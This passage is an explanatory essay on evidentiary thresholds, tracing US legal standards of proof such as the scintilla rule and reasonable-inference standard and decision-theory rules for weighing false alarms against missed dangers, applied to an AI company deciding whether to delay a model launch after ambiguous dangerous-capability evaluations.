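# How much evidence of a risk is enough to act on

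## What an evidentiary threshold is

An evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence must be before someone takes a given action. Courts use thresholds that the law fixes in set phrases, such as "more likely than not" or "beyond reasonable doubt", which lawyers call standards of proof. A doctor deciding whether to operate also needs a threshold, even if nobody has written it down. Overwhelming evidence leads to the same decision under almost any threshold, but when the evidence is weak or points both ways, the decision can depend on the threshold alone.

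Suppose a company plans to launch a new AI model next week. Its staff have run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. One set tested whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model answered some hard laboratory questions well and others badly. Volunteers who used it did slightly better on practice tasks than volunteers who did not, but the difference could be due to chance. The company's safety policy sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards, and the staff can't tell whether the model has reached it. They still have to make a decision, because the launch will go ahead if they do nothing.

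The company can make two mistakes. If it holds back a harmless model, that is a false alarm, and everyone who would have made good use of the model goes without it. If it launches the model and the model does give some novice the missing help, that is a missed danger.

Raising the threshold means holding back fewer harmless models but releasing more dangerous ones. Suppose four of twenty tested models are dangerous, but nobody knows which four. A company that holds back every model with any worrying result might stop all four, along with ten harmless ones. A company that waits for a clear demonstration of danger might hold back only one harmless model but release three dangerous ones. Thresholds between these two would give intermediate results. To reduce both kinds of error, the company needs better tests, which take time to develop.

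Judges have long considered this exchange. In 1967, for example, a family court judge in New York heard the case of a twelve-year-old boy accused of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge acknowledged that the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that guilt was more likely than not. The judge found against the boy and sent him to a training school for eighteen months, with possible extensions until he turned eighteen. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision because it raised the threshold to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, not because the evidence had changed.

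Justice Harlan agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion to explain what a standard of proof does. He argued that people in a courtroom can only form beliefs about what probably happened, and that some of those beliefs will be wrong. If criminal trials used a preponderance standard, courts would free fewer guilty people but run a far greater risk of convicting innocent ones. Harlan concluded that the choice of standard should depend on how bad each error is compared with the other. Decision theory expresses this comparison as a formula.

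### How much risk, how sure, and who must show it

An argument about whether a model is "too risky" to launch often mixes several questions. People may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, how sure they must be that the risk is that high, or who must provide the evidence. They can agree on any one of these and still disagree about the launch.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk, stated in terms of how likely a harm is and how severe. Other industries have had such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly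 acceptable below one in a million. An AI company could likewise limit how much a launch may raise the probability of a certain kind of attack, but as of 2024 companies did not appear to have done so.

A number like that doesn't settle how sure anyone must be that the model exceeds the limit. Suppose the company's board has agreed that a launch must not raise the yearly probability of a biological attack by more than one in 10,000. An adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that this model would raise it by one in 1,000, and a 70% chance that it would add nothing. Board members could all accept the limit and the adviser's figures but still disagree about the evidentiary threshold, and so about whether a 30% chance of exceeding the limit is reason enough to delay.

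A board that trusted the 30% figure and had written its limit in terms of average risk would not need a second threshold. It could multiply the 30% chance by the risk of one in 1,000 to get an average risk of three in 10,000, which is above the limit, and call off the launch.

The 30%, however, may be little better than a guess. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they list how to treat uncertainty among the value judgements that anyone setting a risk threshold has to make. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 166 experts surveyed in late 2024 generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating these risks are lacking, which makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed a risk threshold.

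For that reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm will result, because the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society has prepared. This is sensible, but the company must still decide how sure it has to be that the model has the capability. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to assess too.

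The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the matter stays unclear. In the launch meeting, unclear results mean that the model launches if the safety staff must show it is dangerous, but waits if the product staff must show it is safe. Criminal courts assign the burden in advance by presuming innocence, so the prosecution must prove its case and the defendant need not prove anything. Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* recounts that an English judge called this asymmetry the golden thread of the criminal law.

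Lawyers divide this duty into two. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the question to be heard. The judge alone decides whether a party has met it, and a party that hasn't can lose before the jury considers anything. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides at the end, to the standard the law sets. The burden of production may shift between the parties during a case, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party that had it at the start.

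The evidence needed to get a hearing is normally much weaker than the evidence needed to win. Under the old scintilla rule, for instance, any relevant evidence, however slight, was enough to send a question to the jury, which could still reject the evidence. The distinction is also useful outside courtrooms. A tester with one alarming transcript may have enough evidence to get the launch discussed but far too little to stop it. If managers confuse the two thresholds, they may refuse to discuss weak evidence because it would not justify a delay. They may also start delaying launches over everything worth discussing, and testers will then probably learn to report less.

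### The ladder of legal standards

American law sets different standards of evidence for different actions. A police officer may stop someone on a suspicion too weak to justify an arrest, and may arrest someone on evidence too weak for a jury to properly convict. The table compares Gardiner's summary of the probabilities that scholars assign to these standards with the average answers that *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports from 124 American trial judges.

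| Standard | An action it permits | Scholars' range, from Gardiner | Judges' average, from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence | A prison board takes away time off for good behaviour | No figure | Not asked |
| Reasonable suspicion | Police stop a person and search them briefly | About 10–50% | 42.1% |
| Probable cause | Police make an arrest | About 30–60% | 49.7% |
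| Preponderance of the evidence | A court finds for the plaintiff in a civil suit | Over 50% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A court commits a person to a mental hospital | About 65–75% | 73.4% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A court convicts a defendant of a crime | About 90–95% | 90.1% |

The lowest threshold requires very little evidence. In the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), a guard at a Massachusetts prison heard a commotion, found an inmate bleeding from the mouth and saw three others jogging away together down a fenced walkway. No direct evidence showed which of them, if any, had struck him, and the injured man stated in writing that they had not caused his injuries. A disciplinary board still found two of the men guilty and revoked sentence reductions they had earned for good behaviour. The Court upheld the decision, although it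 granted that one might call the evidence meager. A judge reviewing such a decision looks only for some evidence in the record that supports the board, without weighing the evidence or deciding who was telling the truth. This standard has no probability attached to it, and it would be hard to say what one would mean.

The figures for the higher standards are less reliable than they look. The judges were a convenience sample, surveyed at training conferences between 2007 and 2012, and they disagreed widely on some standards. For reasonable suspicion, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 22.5 percentage points. A judge one standard deviation below the average would accept a stop at about 20%, while a judge one above it would want about 65%. The judges agreed much more closely on the standards that decide the outcome of trials, and their average for beyond reasonable doubt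 was close to the results of two earlier surveys of judges, the first done some forty years before. They also put probable cause less than five points below preponderance, although in law probable cause is supposed to be clearly easier to meet.

Courts mostly decline to set numerical thresholds. The Supreme Court has said that probable cause cannot be turned into a percentage. Federal appeals courts have held that a trial judge need not even define reasonable doubt for the jury (Pi, Parisi and Luppi 2020), and Illinois tells its judges not to define it. Harlan had some sympathy with this reluctance, and in *Winship* he quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet invented a way to measure the intensity of human belief.

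Courts occasionally put a number on the standard of proof, and this tends to cause trouble. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* opens with a robbery case from Washington, D.C., in which the only evidence against a juvenile came from a victim who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. In 2004 an appeals court threw out the finding of guilt, partly because most judges in an older survey had set the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard a search for "fool's gold". He had a point, at least in this case, because a witness's rating of her own confidence is not the probability that the accused is guilty.

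Gardiner raises a deeper objection, that a probability may be the wrong way to express the standards. Suppose a taxi hits a woman at night, and she can prove only that the Red Taxi company runs 75% of the taxis in town. It is more likely than not that a red taxi hit her, yet courts would not hold the company liable on this alone. Now suppose instead that half the town's taxis are red, she saw a red one, and tests show she gets the colour right 70% of the time. Courts are much readier to find for her, even though the probability is lower. Philosophers disagree about why. The example seems to show that a percentage leaves out something courts care about, so the numbers in the table are best taken as a rough guide to the order of the standards and the distances between them.

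The U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) describes the purpose of a standard of proof as dividing the risk of error between the parties. The two sides share that risk about equally in an ordinary suit over money, while society takes on nearly all of it in a criminal trial. *Addington* concerned a man whose mother had asked the state to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely, and the Court had to decide where his case belonged between these two.

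The U.S. Supreme Court settled on clear and convincing evidence. It found a preponderance too low because the man stood to lose far more from a mistake than the state did. It declined to require the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because doctors and family would keep watching a patient after he was committed and could get a mistake corrected. Psychiatric diagnosis also yields certainty so seldom that the Court doubted whether a state could ever prove to that standard that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. The company with the muddled test results faces a similar problem. If no test it could run before next week would give that degree of certainty, a rule that requires such certainty before any delay ensures that the launch goes ahead.

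## The scintilla rule and the reasonable-inference standard in court

In an American civil lawsuit, the defendant can ask the judge to end the case before a jury decides it by arguing that the plaintiff, who usually bears the burden of proof, has too little evidence. Lawyers call this a motion for summary judgment if it comes before trial and relies on documents and sworn statements. During a trial, the traditional name is a motion for a directed verdict, because the judge used to tell the jurors which verdict to return. How much evidence the plaintiff needs to defeat the motion depends on whether the court follows the scintilla rule or the stricter reasonable-inference standard.

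### What the judge decides

The judge first works out which disputed facts could change the result and ignores the rest. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), the judge must then believe the opposing party's evidence on the remaining facts and draw every justifiable inference in favour of that party, meaning the one opposing the motion. If one witness says the traffic light was red and another says it was green, the judge assumes whichever answer helps that party, because deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job.

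Judges sometimes end a case before trial without taking the losing side's evidence as true, and higher courts can correct them. In *Tolan v. Cotton* (2014), Tolan had sued a police officer for using excessive force, and the lower courts ended the case before trial. The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision because that court had not taken Tolan's evidence as true.

After reading the evidence this generously, the judge decides whether it is enough for a jury. Under the scintilla rule, any relevant evidence is enough. Evidence is relevant if it is even slightly more probable when the disputed fact is true than when it is false, which means its likelihood ratio is above one. Under the reasonable-inference standard, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find the fact from the evidence. If the evidence passes the court's test, the jury decides the case; otherwise,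 the judge enters judgment for the other side.

Passing either test only gets a plaintiff's case to the jury. *The Rise of Directed Verdict* (Lerner, 2013) describes an 1856 will dispute in Kentucky, which followed the scintilla rule. One jury had already failed to agree, and the trial judge thought the evidence against the will so weak that he ordered the next jury to uphold it. Kentucky's highest court agreed that the evidence was weak, and said that if the jury had rejected the will, the judge should have thrown out the verdict and ordered a new trial. But because there was some evidence against the will, the court said the jury had to be allowed to decide first.

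Under the stricter standard, the evidence needed to reach a jury also depends on how sure the jury must eventually be. This was the issue in *Anderson*, in which Liberty Lobby and its founder, Willis Carto, sued over magazine articles that portrayed them as neo-Nazis. As public figures, they had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the publishers knew the articles were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. They offered evidence that the author had relied on poor sources and that an editor had called the articles "terrible" and "ridiculous" before publication. An appeals court ruled that nine of the disputed statements should go to trial, and that the higher standard of proof did not apply until then.

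The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that when a plaintiff must prove his case at trial by clear and convincing evidence, the judge must ask whether a reasonable jury could find for him by that standard. A scintilla would not be enough even in an ordinary civil case. The evidence needed to reach a jury therefore rises with the standard of proof at trial. Under the scintilla rule, the same small amount of evidence is enough to reach a jury whatever the plaintiff must prove there.

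Two dissenting opinions questioned whether this link would make any difference in practice. Justice Brennan could not imagine evidence good enough for a jury under the preponderance standard but too weak under the clear and convincing one. He asked what a judge should do with a contract dispute in which one witness supports the plaintiff and a hundred support the defendant. Justice Rehnquist imagined a libel plaintiff whose only witness is a convicted perjurer, contradicted by three other people. If the judge has to believe the perjurer, the case goes to the jury under any standard of proof. Both justices were right about cases that depend on one witness's honesty. The standard probably matters more when the judge can accept all the testimony and the parties dispute what follows from it.

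### How the scintilla rule lost ground

Early American juries had more power than modern ones. In 1794, Chief Justice John Jay told the jurors in the U.S. Supreme Court's first jury trial that they had a right to decide the law as well as the facts. Judges directed verdicts in this period, but Lerner finds that in the first half of the nineteenth century nearly all courts allowed this only when the evidence was uncontradicted, so even slight evidence on the other side sent the case to the jury. The disparaging name "scintilla rule", from the Latin for a spark, came later.

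New York was the main exception. From the late 1820s, its judges could keep a case from the jury if they would have set aside a verdict for the plaintiff. In an 1828 case, a carpenter who accused someone of luring away his apprentices had to prove that the defendant knew whose apprentices they were. His evidence was that the boys were young and had mahogany dust on their clothes. The court held that this was too little evidence to send to a jury.

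English judges took a similar course in the 1850s. In a case decided in 1857, a hawker who could not read was looking for the men's room at a railway station at night. He opened a door marked "Lamp-room", fell down some steps and broke two ribs. His lawyer argued that the railway should have kept the door locked, but the judges held that a scintilla of evidence of negligence did not entitle him to a jury. They explained their caution by saying that anyone with experience of the courts knew how a jury would decide such a case against a railway.

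Lerner attributes much of the change to railways. Trains killed and injured many people, and reforms to the law of evidence made it easier to sue. Courts had long barred anyone with a stake in a case from testifying, so an injured person could not describe his own accident. England lifted the ban for parties to civil suits in 1851, and Congress did so for the federal courts in 1864. In Boston, negligence suits rose from about 120 in 1880 to about 3,300 in 1900. Many of these cases rested on conflicting testimony, and judges who distrusted juries wanted more control over the outcome.

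The federal courts turned from the scintilla rule to the reasonable-inference standard in *Improvement Company v. Munson*, a land dispute the U.S. Supreme Court decided in the term that began in December 1871. Three Pennsylvania companies claimed a tract under a survey from 1794. An earlier survey under the same warrant had placed the tract about 22 miles away, and state law made a second survey void unless a state board had ordered it. The companies could produce no such order. They wanted the jury to consider whether the board might have issued one that had since been lost, but they could prove only that a great deal of time had passed.

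Justice Clifford wrote that judges used to have to leave a case to the jury if there was a scintilla of evidence, but that recent decisions had established "a more reasonable rule", under which the judge asks whether the evidence would allow a jury properly to find for the party with the burden of proof. The companies would probably have lost under the old rule too, since the passage of time is hardly evidence that a board gave an order. But later courts relied on Clifford's statement of the rule, and in 1874 the Supreme Court called it absurd to go through the "idle ceremony" of asking a jury for a verdict that the judge would have to set aside.

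Many states followed. Iowa's supreme court declared in 1892 that it was "high time" to change, citing the court time and expense the new rule would save. Kentucky kept the scintilla rule. In 1883, one of its lower appeals courts heard the case of a circus member who had lost a leg in a train derailment. The railroad said he had settled his claim, and he replied that it had got his agreement the day after the wreck, when he was in pain and under the influence of opiates. The court upheld the trial judge's directed verdict for the railroad and refused to apply the scintilla rule, complaining that the rule turned a judge into a figurehead. Kentucky's highest court reversed the judgment in 1884 and reaffirmed the rule.

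That court then reached similar results without changing the scintilla rule. In the 1890s it began to uphold more directed verdicts for railroads, often on the ground that the injured person had been careless too, which barred him from recovering anything.

Alabama kept the scintilla rule until a 1987 statute replaced it with a requirement of substantial evidence. Texas courts still use the word "scintilla", but in almost the opposite sense. According to *Judges, Juries, and Reviewing Courts* (Dorsaneo, 2000), a Texas court may hold that a jury's finding has no evidence behind it if the evidence for a vital fact is "no more than a scintilla". Evidence is more than a scintilla only if it is strong enough for reasonable and fair-minded people to differ about the conclusion, so a Texas judge who looks for "more than a scintilla" is applying the reasonable-inference standard.

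Some scholars doubt that the choice of rule mattered much. Wigmore thought the formulas were so flexible that a court could reach the same result with any of them, and a later writer called the scintilla rule a "judicial legend". Lerner answers that the courts seemed to think it made a difference. Kentucky's record supports her. Through the 1880s, its highest court regularly used the scintilla rule to reverse trial judges who had ended cases in favour of railroads.

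### A death in the rail yard

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the stricter standard to a fatal accident in *Pennsylvania Railroad v. Chamberlain* (1933). Workers in a freight yard sorted cars by pushing them over a low rise and letting them roll down onto branch tracks, with men aboard to work the hand brakes. A brakeman was riding a string of two cars, behind a string of seven and ahead of a string of nine that carried three employees. He fell onto the track, and one or more cars ran over him. The plaintiff claimed that the nine cars had struck his two and thrown him off.

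The three men on the nine cars testified that there had been no collision, as did every other employee in a position to see. The plaintiff had a single witness, a railroad employee named Bainbridge, who stood near the hump, about 900 feet from where the body lay. He had seen the brakeman on his cars, which had slowed to about three miles an hour. The nine cars were four or five car lengths behind and had sped up. Bainbridge looked away and soon heard a loud crash. He did not turn at once, because crashes happened every day in the yard. When he did look, the two strings were moving together and the brakeman had disappeared.

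The trial judge directed a verdict for the railroad, but a divided appeals court reversed. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the majority, found Bainbridge's account suspicious and thought the contradictions left little doubt about it. But he concluded that a jury had to choose between the one witness and the many.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Justice Sutherland pointed out that Bainbridge had heard a crash and only inferred that these two strings had collided. But cars were rolling down from the hump continuously, so the noise could have come from another track, or from the brakeman's own cars running into the seven ahead of him. Sutherland held that the known facts equally supported a collision from behind and these other explanations. In that situation the party with the burden of proof loses, even if a witness says which explanation he believes.

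Bainbridge's statement that the strings were moving together did not help, because he could not have seen whether the front of one string was touching the back of the other. It was near dusk on a misty evening, and the cars were moving almost directly away from him, less than four degrees off a straight line. If he meant only that both strings were rolling the same way, his statement proved nothing. Sutherland added that an inference must in any case give way to direct testimony from eyewitnesses whom nobody had discredited.

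The two explanations may not have had equal support. Bainbridge had just seen the faster string gaining on the slower one, and the brakeman vanished at about the time of the crash. Both facts make a collision between those strings more likely than a crash on some distant track, although they don't rule out a collision with the seven cars in front. Sutherland did not explain how he compared the possibilities. The direct testimony was better support for the decision, but relying on it meant trusting the railroad's employees, including three men whose handling of the nine cars was the subject of the suit. Sutherland said their employment made no difference. *Anderson* later left questions of credibility to the jury, which makes this part of Sutherland's opinion harder to defend.

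Under the scintilla rule, the case would have gone to the jury, because the crash, the shrinking gap and the brakeman's disappearance were all relevant, and nothing more was necessary. The jurors might have believed the railroad's witnesses, and if they had found for the plaintiff, the trial judge could have set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial. Still, the plaintiff might have had a good chance of winning. The few studies that Lerner cites suggest that juries in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries found for the plaintiff in about 70% of personal injury cases.

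### The case for each rule

The scintilla rule leaves the decision to a jury, which has more varied experience than a judge. Justice Ward Hunt made this argument for the U.S. Supreme Court in 1873, in another railroad case. He thought twelve people from different walks of life knew more about everyday affairs than one judge, and could draw wiser conclusions from the same facts.

The rule also helps people who can't get the evidence they need. In *Chamberlain* the brakeman was dead, and everyone who testified about the accident worked for the railroad. A plaintiff in that position may at first have little evidence beyond a suspicious sequence of events.

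A New York case from the 1860s, which Lerner follows through four trials, shows how misleading early evidence can be. A train killed a man driving his sleigh across the tracks, and his widow sued. The railroad produced testimony that he was drunk, drove recklessly and ignored four people who told him to stop. It did not come out until the third trial that much of this was inaccurate and probably perjured. The judge at that trial still ruled against the widow without letting the jury decide, but New York's highest court reversed him, and the jury at the fourth trial found for her. The judge at the first trial had also ruled without letting the jury decide, and if his ruling had stood, the false testimony might never have come to light.

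The widow needed four trials to win, however, and supporters of the stricter standard can fairly object to the burden this puts on others. Each trial uses court time that other people are waiting for. If the evidence is so weak that the judge would set aside any verdict for the plaintiff, the trial achieves little beyond giving the plaintiff another chance to find better evidence. If the judge lets such a verdict stand, the defendant has to pay damages based on a guess.

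Judges who favoured the stricter standard also feared that juries would side with an injured person against a railroad whatever the evidence showed. The 70% figure does not necessarily confirm this, because only about 10 to 20% of the cases filed reached a jury, and those left after settlements and dismissals may have been strong ones. Judges faced pressures too, because after the 1850s voters elected them in most states, and a judge who wanted to keep his seat often needed the support of politicians and the local bar, where railroads had influence.

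The U.S. Supreme Court divided over these arguments in *Galloway v. United States* (1943), a suit about a veteran's insurance. The veteran, a longshoreman, went to France with the Army in April 1918. His government policy covered total and permanent disability, but it lapsed on May 31, 1919, when he failed to pay a premium. His wife sued on his behalf in 1938. The government agreed that he was by then permanently disabled by insanity, but to collect, she had to prove that he was already totally and permanently disabled when the policy lapsed.

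Two men who had served with him described incidents in France. One night he shouted and swore at his officers, and on another, while on guard duty, he screamed that the Germans were coming when they were not. A childhood friend testified that he came home a wreck. He then served in the Navy and again in the Army, where his commanders found him troublesome but did not think he was insane. He deserted in 1922. Apart from his marriage, the evidence included almost nothing about his life from then until 1930, when government doctors began to examine him. A physician who first met him shortly before the trial concluded that he had been insane since July 1918.

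Justice Rutledge, writing for the majority, held that no jury could reasonably infer eight years of continuous insanity from evidence at either end of that period. He also noted that Galloway's wife, who had married him during the missing years and could have described them, never testified, and he concluded that this was a deliberate choice. Letting the jury fill the gap, he wrote, would put "speculation for proof". The gap was a serious weakness, and most readers of the record would probably doubt the claim. But by treating the wife's silence as tactical, Rutledge came close to drawing an inference against Galloway, whose evidence he was supposed to read generously.

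Justice Black dissented, joined by Justices Douglas and Murphy. They would have allowed directed verdicts only in the clearest cases. Casebriefs' *Galloway v. United States*, a study aid, summarizes their test as requiring a complete absence of evidence. The Seventh Amendment, adopted in 1791, guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. Annenberg Classroom's *7th Amendment Does Not Prevent 'Directed Verdict'* quotes the dissenters' complaint that the Court had "slowly worn away a major portion" of that guarantee.

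The constitutional argument depends on what a defendant in 1791 could do when the plaintiff's evidence was weak. He could file a demurrer to the evidence, asking the judge to rule that it was legally insufficient, but he had to accept all of it as true and lost the whole case if the judge ruled against him. Or he could wait for the verdict and ask for a new trial, but if he got one, the plaintiff could try again before another jury. By contrast, a defendant who moves for a directed verdict can still put his own case to the jury if the motion fails, and the plaintiff doesn't get another chance if it succeeds.

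Rutledge replied that the Amendment preserved jury trial in "only its most fundamental elements". A defendant who demurred did not have to face a second jury, and one who sought a new trial did not have to risk the whole case on the motion, so in his view neither burden could be essential. This is a good answer to the claim that the Constitution requires one burden in particular, but it doesn't show that a defendant in 1791 could have avoided both. Precedent also supported Rutledge, since the Court had approved directed verdicts for nearly a century, and he noted that the Amendment did not by itself apply to suits against the government.

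The legal scholar Suja Thomas has more recently argued that when judges ask what a "reasonable jury" could find, they rely on their own view of the evidence. A judge deciding a motion has no jury to consult, so she must imagine one, and it may well agree with her. Justice Brennan raised a related concern in *Anderson*. The majority told judges to ask whether the evidence was too one-sided for a trial, but not to weigh it, and he could not see how they could do both.

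The experienced judges in *Chamberlain* disagreed about what a reasonable jury could do with Bainbridge's story. This lends some support to Thomas's charge, because it suggests that the standard gives judges a lot of freedom. But Hand plainly doubted the story and still voted to send it to a jury, so a judge can separate her own opinion from those others might reasonably hold. Higher courts can also correct judges who fail to do this, as in *Tolan*. And the scintilla rule needs a judge too, to decide whether evidence is relevant. These replies show that judges can keep their own views out of the decision, but they don't establish how often this happens.

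### Courts reviewing decisions already made

Slight evidence can decide a case when a court is reviewing someone else's decision. In *Superintendent v. Hill*, the case of the inmates whom a guard saw jogging away from an injured man, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that only "some evidence" was needed to uphold the loss of their credits for good behaviour. A plaintiff who met the scintilla rule still had to convince a jury, but the prison board had already found these inmates guilty, so they lost the credits once the Court found some evidence against them.

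A low threshold thus worked against the inmates, although it would have helped them as plaintiffs trying to reach a jury. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has applied the same test to a federal prisoner who lost credits over three disciplinary incidents.

Courts reviewing the factual findings of government agencies usually require substantial evidence. In *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court defined this as more than a mere scintilla, meaning relevant evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support the conclusion. The wording is close to the test for sending a case to a jury. But the agency has already made its finding, so a court upholds the finding if it considers the evidence adequate, even if it would have decided differently.

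That can be hard on the person who lost before the agency. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Social Security Administration had denied a man some disability benefits, partly because an expert testified about how many jobs he could still do. She declined to hand over the private survey data behind her figures. The U.S. Supreme Court held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence, and remarked that the threshold was not high. The man's lawyer could question her about the figures but could not check them against the data.

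## Setting the threshold by the costs of the two errors

Neither the scintilla rule nor the reasonable-inference standard takes direct account of how much harm a wrong decision would do. Two years before Justice Harlan argued in *Winship* for comparing the two errors, the legal scholar John Kaplan had shown how to express the comparison as a number. His *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968) treats a verdict as a choice under uncertainty. Jurors can't be sure of avoiding both kinds of mistake, so they should choose the option with the lower expected harm, which is the harm a mistake would do multiplied by its probability.

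### Deriving the rule

Suppose a company must decide whether to hold back a new model. Call the cost of a false alarm F, the cost of a missed danger M, and the probability that the model is dangerous p. Holding the model back is a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost of doing so is (1 − p) × F. Launching is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × M. The company should hold the model back when

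p × M > (1 − p) × F

and solving for p gives the threshold:

act when p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Only the ratio matters, so making both errors twice as bad doesn't change the threshold. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this point against a common defence of the criminal standard, that the stakes in a criminal trial are high. High stakes make it worse to acquit the guilty as well as to convict the innocent, so they justify a stricter standard only if they make wrongful convictions worse by a larger factor.

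Kaplan's rule for trials is the same formula with different letters. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, he would convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person and Di is how bad it is to convict an innocent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a threshold of 90% if a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in an ordinary civil suit.

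Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, applies the formula to the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and gets a threshold of 91%. The company's threshold is 9.1% because the ratio is reversed, with failing to act ten times as bad as acting unnecessarily.

People often act against something that is probably harmless. One example in the MIT notes is whether a preponderance of the evidence would be the right standard for deciding whether to hire a possible child molester as a teacher. Most schools would turn an applicant away on much less evidence. Doctors also treat patients who are probably healthy if the treatment is cheap and the disease is deadly. Medicine has its own threshold method. In *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie credit it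 to Pauker and Kassirer and recommend it because fuller decision models often take too much time in a clinic.

The formula gives the right answer only if F and M measure the whole difference between acting and not acting. Suppose a dangerous model would do 11 units of harm but also give its users 1 unit of benefit. Holding it back avoids a net loss of 10 units, so M is 10. If a rival's model would do half of that harm anyway, holding this one back prevents only 5.5 units of harm, and its users still lose the 1 unit of benefit. M falls to 4.5, and the threshold doubles to about 18%.

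Kaplan's critics made a similar point about trials. His version counts the costs of the two errors but gives no value to correct verdicts, and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe proposed a formula that includes them. Jellema reports that scholars who all assumed a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal reached standards anywhere from 55% to 95%, depending on how they valued correct verdicts. One of them gave a correct conviction a value of 1, a correct acquittal 0, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. Convicting instead of acquitting then gains 2 (M) if the defendant is guilty and loses 10 (F) if he is innocent, so the threshold is 83%.

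### How strong the evidence must be

The threshold is a probability, but a test gives the company a result, not a probability. How far the result should move the company's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, and where the opinion ends up depends also on the prior, the probability of danger before the test. Bayes' theorem combines them most simply in the form of odds: the odds of danger after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, uses this to restate the cost rule as a requirement on the evidence:

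act when the likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (1 − prior)/prior

Suppose 5% of models like this one are dangerous, so the odds against danger are 19 to 1. Multiplying 19 by F/M, which is one tenth, gives a required likelihood ratio of 1.9. The company should act on a result only if it is at least 1.9 times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones.

How strongly evidence points to harm depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency in harmful cases divided by its frequency in benign ones. Kaplow compares evidence that turns up in 1% of harmful cases and 0.1% of benign ones with evidence that turns up in 20% of harmful cases and 80% of benign ones. The first kind has a likelihood ratio of 10. The second kind turns up in harmful cases twenty times as often as the first, but its ratio is 0.25, so it counts against harm.

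Suppose the company can use one of two tests. The good test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. It raises the probability of danger from 5% to 19%, which is above the threshold, so the company should hold the model back. The poor test flags 60% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A flag from this test raises the probability only to 7.3%, which is below the threshold, so the company should launch.

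The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such models, of which 50 are dangerous, under four policies.

| Policy | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Always act | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Follow the good test | 5 | 190 | 240 |
| Follow the poor test | 20 | 380 | 580 |

The company would do better to launch every model than to act on the poor test, and better still to get the good test. A flag from the poor test is real evidence of danger, and acting on these flags catches 30 dangerous models and prevents 300 units of harm. But it also holds back 380 safe models, a loss of 380 units.

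Even the good test can look bad if all errors are counted equally. Of the 235 models it flags, 190 are safe. Following it leads to 195 errors, while never acting leads to only 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a threshold of 50% gives the lowest expected number of errors. Neither test can raise the probability of danger that high, so a company with a 50% threshold would never act. It would make the fewest errors, but they would cost more than twice as much as the errors from following the good test.

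An error that is ten times as bad as another also won't necessarily occur a tenth as often. The company considers a missed danger as bad as ten false alarms, but following the good test leads to 38 false alarms for each missed danger. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, a 90% threshold in criminal trials does not guarantee nine wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The number of errors of each kind depends on the threshold, how many defendants are guilty, and how strong the evidence against the defendants is.

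Developers seldom know error rates as exactly as this example assumes. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats test results as a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, because a test that is not sensitive enough can miss a capability.

### What this means for the two legal rules

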